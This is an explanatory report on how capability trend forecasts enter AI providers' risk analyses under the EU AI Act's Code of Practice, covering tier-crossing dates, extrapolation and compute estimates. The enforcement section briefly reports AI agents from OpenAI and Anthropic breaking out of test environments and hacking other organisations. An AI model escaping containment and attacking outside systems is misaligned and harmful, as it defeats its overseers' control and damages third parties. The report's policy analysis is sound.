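# Capability trend forecasts in the regulatory risk analysis of frontier AI

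## What are capability trend forecasts and provider risk analyses?

A capability trend forecast is a prediction of what AI models will be able to do in the future. Forecasters make one by extending a series of past measurements, such as test scores, or by asking experts where the series is heading. A provider risk analysis is a company's study of the large-scale harm its AI model could cause. "Provider" is the term the European Union's AI Act uses for a company that develops an AI model and places it on the EU market. The Act has required these studies for the most capable models since August 2025, and the accompanying code of practice lets companies use forecasts as part of the evidence.

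Risk analyses include forecasts because a provider can only test the models it has. It must also answer questions about models that do not exist yet, such as how soon one will be dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. To answer such questions, it needs to estimate how fast capabilities are growing.

### Which models the Act covers

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security,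 fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever the best models improve.

The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. A provider can contest the presumption by showing what the model can and cannot do, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*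 (2025).

A fixed threshold fits poorly with a relative definition. Recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the initial threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend it when necessary. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had complained about the threshold a year earlier, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they pointed to estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Whom the law should cover therefore depends partly on a forecast of computing power.

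The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists four extra duties for providers of systemic-risk models. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level; track and report serious incidents; and keep the model and its hardware secure. Forecasts matter mainly for the duty to assess and mitigate risks. According to the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of older ones have until August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, sent its first formal requests for information, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

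### The Code and its documents

Article 55 does not specify how a company should assess a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, only the last concerns systemic risk, and "the Code" here means that chapter.

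Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The list does not show which companies have systemic-risk models, because any provider of general-purpose models may sign.

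The Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, has to show by other adequate means that it meets Article 55. In its published answers on signing, the European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. According to the Code's opening objectives, even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

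Most of the risk analysis is in two documents, the Framework and the Model Report. The Framework covers the whole company and sets out how a provider assesses and limits systemic risk across its models. The Model Report normally covers one model and describes the risks the provider found, the safeguards it put in place and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must give this report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market.

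Providers use risk tiers to decide what is acceptable. A risk tier is a measurable level, defined in terms of what a model can do, that corresponds to a certain amount of risk. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offers a template for companies called *Safety Security Framework*, in which the sample tier for cyberattacks begins with a model that can autonomously carry out attacks of a given sophistication. The Code does not prescribe that wording, and providers write their own tiers, but they must always do so for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. AI Frontiers argues in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* that fixing the levels early prevents a company from deciding what counts as unacceptable just when it wants to launch.

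At least one tier must be above the model's current abilities, and the Framework must include an estimate of when the provider will first have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. Estimating this date, called the tier-crossing date, is the most direct use of a forecast in the process.

The Code also uses the term "model-independent information" for evidence about a risk that is not tied to a particular model. Examples include scientific literature, records of past incidents, and forecasts of general trends. A new model's score on its provider's hacking test is evidence about that model, whereas a trend line through the scores of many companies' models over several years is model-independent.

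### The trends and the people who measure them

Some trends concern the inputs to AI: training compute (the number of operations used to train a model), algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given level of performance requires), and the supply of data and energy. Others concern results. A benchmark index combines scores from many tests into one number for general capability. A time horizon measures capability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI agent can complete.

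Epoch AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, produces much of the data on inputs and runs the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its staff estimate how much compute went into notable models and track data centre construction using satellite images and permits. Most of its money comes from donors. Epoch AI's *Our funding* page lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the EU AI Office, and discloses that Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. The index grew out of a method that Epoch AI (2026) developed with Google DeepMind researchers, in a project Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch AI asks for full editorial independence over what it publishes and does not lobby.

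METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, and it developed the time-horizon measure. According to METR's *Why donate?* page, the length of tasks that agents can complete has doubled about every seven months for six years. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. The companies do give it large amounts of free model access, and it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Barnes wrote on METR's behalf in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She gave the example of donations from individual employees of AI companies, which METR accepted under conditions at the time but has since ruled out.

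The customers and partners of Epoch AI and METR include the companies under assessment, and METR, too, has a contract with the AI Office. METR also paid for a benchmark that Epoch AI was building, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, was on Epoch AI's board as of January 2026. None of this is evidence that either group has skewed its numbers. But if a provider cites both groups and the AI Office checks the citation with both, those are not four independent opinions.

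### How an extrapolation works

Many of these series grow by a constant factor per year and not by a constant amount. Suppose a quantity doubles every d months and stands at x₀ today. After t months it will be

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. This is why forecasters plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis are equal multiplications. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and extending it is easy. To find when the quantity reaches some threshold x*, set x(t) equal to x* and solve for t:

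t* = d · log₂(x*/x₀)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come, and d is the time each one takes.

If today's best models can complete tasks that take a person 1 hour, that figure doubles every 6 months, and a provider has set its next risk tier to begin at 16 hours, the trend would reach the tier after four doublings, or 24 months.

If the true doubling time is 4 months, models cross the threshold after 16 months, and if it is 8 months, after 32. An error in the doubling time adds up over every remaining doubling, so it matters little for a near threshold and a great deal for a distant one. Errors in the threshold or in the estimate of current capability matter less. If the danger begins at 32 hours, or today's models manage only half an hour, the crossing comes just one doubling, or 6 months, later.

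In real data, the points scatter around the trend line, and the line is an estimate. A confidence interval for the line expresses uncertainty about where it runs. A prediction interval is a range for the next individual model, so it also includes the scatter. If s_line is the standard error of the line at the forecast date and s is the typical distance of individual models from the line, both in doublings, the standard error for a new model is √(s_line² + s²).

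Suppose that in the made-up case s_line is 0.6 at month 24 and s is 0.8. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. For the line, that is 1.2 doublings either side of 16 hours, or roughly 7 to 37 hours. For a new model, the combined standard error is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 doubling, so the interval is 4 to 64 hours. More data would narrow the line's interval towards nothing, but the new model's interval would still include the scatter. A provider planning for its next model needs the wider interval, and a chart that shades only the line's interval will make that model look more predictable than it is.

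The scatter also means that a model can reach the threshold before the trend line does. At month 18, the trend line is at 8 hours. If the scatter is roughly bell-shaped, a model released that month has a better than one in ten chance of reaching 16 hours or more, a full doubling above the line. The tier is crossed when the first model reaches 16 hours, so the estimate of 24 months may well be too late.

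Both intervals assume that the old trend continues, but it may not. Epoch AI found signs in its own index that progress sped up around April 2024. An interval calculated from earlier data, assuming one steady trend, does not account for such a change.

An expert who knows of a promising training method can allow for it before it shows up in any score, which an extrapolation cannot do. But nobody else can rerun the expert's calculation. With an extrapolation, anyone who has the data and the formula should get the same date, and can find the mistake if they do not. The Code lists forecasting of general trends separately from expert interviews and panels among its sources of model-independent information. The two are less separate in practice, because whoever extrapolates a trend has to judge which models belong in the series, where it starts, and whether one line or two fits it best.

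## Where does the Code of Practice allow or require forecasts?

The Code requires a provider to forecast its own models, but only suggests forecasting the field as a whole. A provider must estimate when it will have a more dangerous model and describe how it expects its models to develop over the coming months. The Code mentions forecasts of general trends by name only once, in a list of optional methods.

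The provisions below are from the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. "Required" means that a measure explicitly requires a look ahead or evidence for one. "Example" means that the measure lists one as an option. "Implied" means that a provider needs some expectation about the future to comply with the measure.

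| Provision | What the provider does | Status | Kind of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital (g) | Takes extrapolation into account when identifying risks | Guidance | Adoption rates, research and development |
| 1.1(2)(c) | Estimates tier-crossing dates, with reasons | Required | Its own future models, risk by risk |
| 1.2 | Sets trigger points for lighter tests | Implied | Capability growth between tests |
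| 1.3 | Checks that the Framework is adequate | Required | Development, release and use over 12 months |
| 2.1 | Lists possible risks | Implied | Any trends it has gathered |
| 3.1(6) | Gathers model-independent information | Example | General trends |
| 3.2 to 3.4 | Designs tests, then models and estimates risks | Implied | Any trends it has gathered |
| 3.5 | Monitors released models to inform the date estimates | Required (best efforts) | Evidence for a forecast |
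| 4.1 | Adds a safety margin | Implied | Capability gains after the assessment |
| 4.2 | Acts on risks that may soon be unacceptable | Implied | The near future of the model at hand |
| 6.1 | Sets a security goal | Implied | Expected capabilities |
| 7.2(2) | States when its safety justification would fail | Required | Foreseeable conditions, without dates |
| 7.3(4) | Describes further development | Required | The next six months |
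| 7.5 | Reports changes in the risk landscape | Example | Scaling laws and new techniques |
| 7.6 | Updates the Model Report | Implied | Material changes to come |

### Precaution and extrapolation

The recitals explain how to read the measures but do not add duties. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a possible serious harm. The principle applies particularly to risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. Under the recital, providers should therefore consider extrapolations of "current adoption rates and research and development trajectories" when they identify systemic risks.

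This is the Code's clearest endorsement of extrapolation, but it covers only which risks go on the list, not whether a risk is acceptable. A rising trend can justify listing a risk before any model has shown the dangerous ability. The recital does not support removing a risk because a trend looks slow, since limited data are the reason for precaution.

### The Framework

The Code's most demanding forecast is in Measure 1.1, which requires the provider to estimate, for each risk with risk tiers, when a tier will be crossed. The provider may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts produced with other providers. It must justify the estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

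The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a provider may give a single date but must also state its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, the hypothetical provider whose next tier begins at 16-hour tasks could not write only "in about 24 months". It would also have to state which doubling time it assumes and how far the date would move if that assumption were wrong.

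The wording also means that the date to forecast is when the provider will *have* a model above the tier, which may be months before customers can use it. Public charts usually date models by their release, so a provider that takes its crossing date from one will get a date that is too late by roughly the length of its own internal testing.

The duty continues after a tier is crossed, because there must always be a higher tier with its own date to estimate. Measure 1.1 also requires a high-level description of the safeguards that each tier would need. The time until a tier is crossed is the time available to build its safeguards.

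Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, for instance after a certain period or amount of training compute. Measure 1.1 requires the provider to justify those points. The justification does not have to include a forecast, but the provider would struggle to defend testing every six months without some idea of how much a model can change in that time.

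Under Measure 1.3, at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, the provider must check whether its Framework is still adequate, given how it expects to develop, release and use its models over the following 12 months. It must check sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has undermined or will undermine the Framework. One example in the Code is a model that is likely to develop materially changed capabilities, so a forecast alone can trigger an early check.

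For the made-up provider, the trend rises from 1 hour to 4 hours over those 12 months, which is two doublings short of the tier's 16-hour threshold. If individual models scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, a model would have to be 2.5 standard deviations above the line to reach the tier. The chance of that is below 1% for any one model, provided the line is right. The provider could reasonably assume in its planning for the year that it will stay below the tier, though not if the tier began at 4 hours, because the trend reaches that level by the end of the year.

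Unlike the Code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require developers to estimate when their models will cross a capability threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set and assess capability thresholds, and to review it at least once a year. Its main forward-looking element is its definition of catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable" risk. The RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans. A company that writes one document for both the Code and SB 53, like METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), therefore has to include these estimates to satisfy the Code.

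### Does Measure 3.1 require a trend forecast?

Most of the remaining steps concern a particular model. Under Measure 2.1, the provider lists the systemic risks that could stem from the model, based partly on model-independent information. Under Measure 3.1, the provider gathers such information for each risk, "using methods such as" web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, analysis of past incidents, "forecasting of general trends", expert interviews or panels, and consultation of the wider public.

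The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rules. The same approach works for Measure 3.1.

The wording does not make any single method compulsory. "Such as" introduces examples, and "and/or" before the last item allows any combination. The drafters used "including" for lists that set a minimum, but not for this one. The provider must gather information with a breadth and depth appropriate to the risk. If it can do that from published research and incident records, it may leave out trend forecasts.

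The Code's examples of general trends are algorithmic efficiency, compute use, data availability and energy use. All four are inputs to AI rather than capabilities. The examples do not include benchmark scores or time horizons, the subjects of the best-known forecasts. A strict reader could conclude that capability forecasts fall outside Measure 3.1.

That reading is weak because the four trends follow an "e.g.", so they are only examples of "general trends". The same list includes market analyses, which may focus on the capabilities of other companies' models, and recital (g) refers to the research and development trajectories of models. The Code's purpose also supports including capability trends. Under recital (i), the Code should be read in a way that keeps it effective as AI changes, and risk tiers are defined in terms of capabilities.

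The choice of examples still matters in practice, because a provider can use a listed method by forecasting only compute and efficiency without learning when it will reach a tier. To forecast that, it must also estimate how much capability the extra compute and efficiency will add, and that estimate has its own error.

### From a forecast to a decision

A provider may choose whether to gather a trend forecast under Measure 3.1, but it must take into account whatever it gathers. Measure 3.2 requires the provider to draw on model-independent information when designing its tests. For example, if benchmark trends suggest that the next generation of models will solve nearly all of a test, the provider has reason to prepare a harder one in advance.

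Measure 3.3 then requires the provider to model the risk by setting out the steps through which the model could lead to harm. Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. For both, it must take into account at least the information from the earlier steps. The provider may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a label such as "moderate", or a cell in a risk matrix. It can therefore reduce a prediction interval to the word "unlikely", and someone reading the matrix cannot tell whether the upper end of the interval would have put the risk in a different cell.

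These rules also give a provider a reason to avoid making a trend forecast if it expects the result to be alarming, because it can rely on other methods and have no forecast to take into account. The tier-crossing date limits this incentive somewhat, since the provider has to justify an estimate of its own progress in any case. But that estimate is part of the Framework, and no measure expressly requires the provider to use it when estimating a particular model's risk.

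Under Measure 3.5, the provider must use "best efforts" after release to gather information that helps it estimate the tier-crossing dates in its Framework. The companies that have signed the Code discuss its application in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At the taskforce's meeting of 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on the use of released models can contribute to risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data can show that a model is more capable in users' hands than it was in tests. In that case, the provider's forecast started from too low a capability level, and its estimated tier-crossing date is probably too late.

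Measure 4.1 requires the provider to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Under the second example, a provider whose earlier forecasts regularly underestimated how fast capabilities would improve has reason to widen the margin in any assessment that relies on a new forecast.

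Such a margin has to cover a model's improvement after release. Suppose the best models' time horizon doubles every six months, and better tools and further training improve an already released model at half that pace. After six months, the released model's time horizon has grown by half a doubling, or about 40%. If it started at 12 hours, it is now about 17 hours, which puts the model in a tier that begins at 16 hours. The provider would have needed a margin of more than 4 hours at release.

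Measure 4.2 applies the same thinking to the decision to proceed. A provider must act if a model's risks are unacceptable or "reasonably foreseeable to be soon" unacceptable. The Code does not define "soon". Acting can mean adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, followed by another round of risk analysis.

The rule concerns the risks of the existing model, so the provider needs to know how far new tools, more computing time per answer and further training are likely to improve that model's capabilities, and whether its safeguards will hold. A trend line through many companies' models is easy to misapply here because it describes their successors. It might show that some model will cross a tier next spring without showing that the provider's model will.

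General trends are more useful for security. Under Measure 6.1, the provider decides which attackers its defences should be able to stop, taking into account the current and expected capabilities of its models. A more capable model is a more attractive target, and strong protection takes time to install, so even a rough forecast can show the provider that it should start early.

### The Model Report

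Measure 7.2 requires the provider to state in the Model Report the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its case for release would no longer hold. The provider does not have to give a date. It could write, for example, that its reasoning fails if the doubling time of time horizons drops below four months. Under Measure 7.6, such a drop would be an example of grounds for updating the report. A forecast written this way is useful even if it turns out to be wrong, because the provider has said in advance what would count as a serious error.

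Measure 7.3 adds a description of the next six months: the techniques and assets the provider intends to use to develop the model further, how future versions and more advanced models may differ from current ones, and which new safeguards it plans. A provider can answer much of this from its own plans, including those for its next training run, which public trend lines cannot show, but it is harder to predict what that run will produce.

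Measure 7.5 requires the provider to report whether its model materially changes the risk landscape. Examples include a scaling law (a systematic relationship between an input such as compute and a model's performance) that suggests new ways to improve capabilities, and a new architecture that makes much better use of computing power. Such information could change everybody's forecasts, and the AI Office could learn of a structural break while outside forecasters are still extending the old trend.

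Providers must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification. A future change in capabilities can be enough. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with a few exceptions. One exception depends on a short-term forecast, since no update is due if the provider will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.

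### How good does a forecast have to be?

The Code often requires the "state of the art", which its glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models already accept as the best way of doing something, so following it is not enough. The state-of-the-art standard applies to the whole Framework, which contains the tier-crossing dates, and to the methods for modelling and estimating risk.

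Measure 3.1 requires only that information gathering be "appropriate" for the risk. In practice, this may differ little from requiring the state of the art, because under recital (a) appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A trend forecast can hardly do so, so this exception is unlikely to apply to it.

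No measure specifies a forecasting method that meets the standard. A sensible reading is that a provider should know the published methods, be able to explain its choice, and avoid any method that later research has shown to be worse than the alternatives. A method that was good enough for a Framework in 2025 may therefore not be good enough for its successor. The provider must also keep a record of the method it chose.

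### Enforcement

The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, but the AI Office uses the Code to assess the companies that rely on it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

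A forecast that turns out to be wrong should not in itself lead to a fine, since Recital (d) treats information about future developments as subject to change. A date given without reasons might, because Measure 1.1 requires the reasons and the AI Office can ask to see them. The AI Office will find it harder to compare dates between companies. Martino Lena complains that it has to enforce definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare. Risk tiers have this problem, since each provider writes its own. If one company expects to cross its next cyberattack tier in 2027 and another in 2029, the second may be progressing more slowly, or it may have set the tier higher.

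Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first requests for information, in August 2026, included additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The reported questions were about these breaches, not about any forecast. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and had not opened a formal case, though one could follow that month or in January.

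People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the exemption covers these incidents. The outcome also matters for forecasts, because a provider crosses a tier when it first has the model, but the Act may not apply until the model is ready for sale if the exemption covers internal testing.

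## How reliable are forecasts of compute and algorithmic efficiency?

A forecast of capabilities based on inputs needs estimates of chip supply, training compute and algorithmic progress. Outsiders can measure fairly well how fast the world's supply of AI chips is growing, but they mostly have to guess how much compute any single model took to train. Their estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from no gain to fifty-fold a year.

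### Estimating undisclosed compute

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Epoch AI and other outsiders reconstruct it with one of two formulas. If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they can use

F ≈ 6 · N · D

Here F is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active at any moment, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each token costs about six operations per parameter: two to process it and four to work out how the parameter should change. If outsiders know the hardware instead, they use

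F = number of chips · seconds of training · peak speed of a chip · utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. For example, 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If we know only that training took 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilisation, the total could be anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

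For many leading models, outsiders know neither set of numbers, so they estimate compute from press reports about data centres, from prices, or by comparing a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. The last method is circular if the estimate is then used to study how compute affects benchmark scores.

Vladimir Nesov, who replied to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. When Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its recent models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, he lowered his guesses to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. Those numbers give about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Cutting the parameter count by about a third and halving the tokens per parameter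 reduced the estimate by about three quarters, because a smaller model also gets less data.

Such errors matter less for a trend than for a single model, because the growth rate is still right if outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite growth of 4- to 5-fold a year in the training compute of leading models over the past decade. According to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), Stanford's 2025 AI Index puts the doubling time at five months, or 5.3-fold growth a year. Kumar and Manning give no confidence interval for their range, so a provider should not treat "4 to 5" as one.

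### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from models that perform better than their compute would explain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from a single capability score for each model, combined from many benchmarks, and assume that

S = k · ln F + b

S is the score and F is the training compute. The slope k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe, which includes the data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that a company trained with the same recipe, so that only the compute differs. Three families had enough data for this comparison, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average k was 0.168.

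Subtracting k · ln F from the score of each leading model, where F is compute and k is 0.168, leaves b, which rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a company would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of about six a year.

That figure depends heavily on k. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 alone gives 4-fold a year, from LLaMA 5-fold, and from LLaMA 3.1 20-fold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1- to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they track the models with the best recipes instead of those with the highest scores, their central estimate is 9-fold.

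These forecasts also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which is probably wrong. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

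The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the Act's threshold. The experiments also covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The gap between 1.9 and 6 could therefore come from scale, from later training stages or from methods that companies keep secret. Whatever the cause, a provider cannot assume that a rate measured on small public models applies to its own models.

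The rate may also be rising. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to an analysis reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

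### Why the price of performance falls faster

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. He used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

This differs from the sixfold gain because Roodman measures the dollars it takes to use a finished model, whereas Ho and colleagues measure the operations it takes to train one. The price of use also falls when chips get cheaper, when a company accepts a lower profit margin, or when it distils a model by training a small model to imitate a large one. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because producing one takes more compute than its final training run uses.

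A provider that used 13 as its rate of algorithmic efficiency would count cheaper chips twice, because they also contribute to the growth in training compute. With training compute growing 5-fold a year, its 18-month forecast of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) would be about three times too high.

The rate at which prices fall also varies widely around the average of 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with 47-fold at the average rate. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that token prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

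### How small disagreements about effective compute add up

If training compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, effective compute after t years is

E(t) = E₀ · (g · a)^t

One forecaster might expect compute to grow 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 6-fold, while another expects 3-fold and 4-fold. All four rates are plausible. The first forecast implies that effective compute, the product of the two, grows 30-fold a year and about 164-fold in 18 months. The second implies growth of 12-fold a year and about 42-fold in 18 months. The annual growth rates differ by a factor of only 1.7 for compute and 1.5 for efficiency, but the forecasts of effective compute differ by a factor of about 4 after 18 months and almost 16 after three years.

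A provider that expects to reach its next risk tier at 100 times today's effective compute would get there in 16 months at the faster rates and 22 months at the slower ones. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency gains span the full range of 1- to 50-fold a year, the date could be 10 to 34 months away.

The gap is smaller in capability scores, because these rise with the logarithm of effective compute. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a factor of 4 in effective compute corresponds to about 0.23 points. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year, so this is about five months of progress, which still matters for planning safeguards.

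### What Anthropic disclosed about its compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability (Kaplan, 2026). He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to backslashN, his colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the FLOP total includes the later stages of training.

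凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledges that the company cannot see their data. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence about Claude but weak evidence about other companies' models.

How much errors in compute estimates affect a forecast depends on how the forecaster used the estimates. Suppose outsiders estimated a company's compute correctly three years ago but now overestimate it threefold. They believe it grew 5-fold a year, when it actually grew about 3.5-fold. They also attribute too much of the rise in scores to compute, so they estimate efficiency gains at 6-fold a year instead of about 8.7-fold. Both pairs of rates multiply to about 30, so correcting the errors would hardly change a forecast that extends the combined trend.

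A forecast that expects a shortage of chips or power to slow AI down would change a lot. If compute stopped growing, the outsiders would expect effective compute to grow 6-fold a year, but it would actually grow 8.7-fold. This assumes algorithms would keep improving without more compute for experiments, which is doubtful. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

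A provider knows its own training compute and can forecast its own tier-crossing date without outside estimates of it, but it needs such estimates to compare itself with others. If it compares its true figures with public estimates that are too high, it will look more efficient than the rest of the industry even when it is average, and it may overestimate how much compute competitors need to reach the same tier.

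### Chips, energy and data

The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* uses newer sales figures and finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year, because recent chips soon make up most of the total.

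Training runs that grow 5-fold a year would then need to double their share of the world's chips every year. Longer runs can postpone the problem but not remove it, so the historical growth rate of training compute is a poor guide to growth more than a few years ahead. Individual companies can outgrow the market for a while. You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* also reports 3-fold annual growth for OpenAI. This spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as training.

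The electrical power needed for training doubles about every year and dataset size every eight months, according to AI Index figures reported by Space War. Power grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more with the same energy. Dataset size alone is a weak indicator, since Patel and Han found a large contribution from better data. Ho and colleagues already count data as part of the training recipe, so a provider that adds a separate gain for better data to their sixfold figure counts that gain twice.

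### How many models will pass the legal thresholds?

Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, they expect 45 to 148, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% intervals. In April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2.

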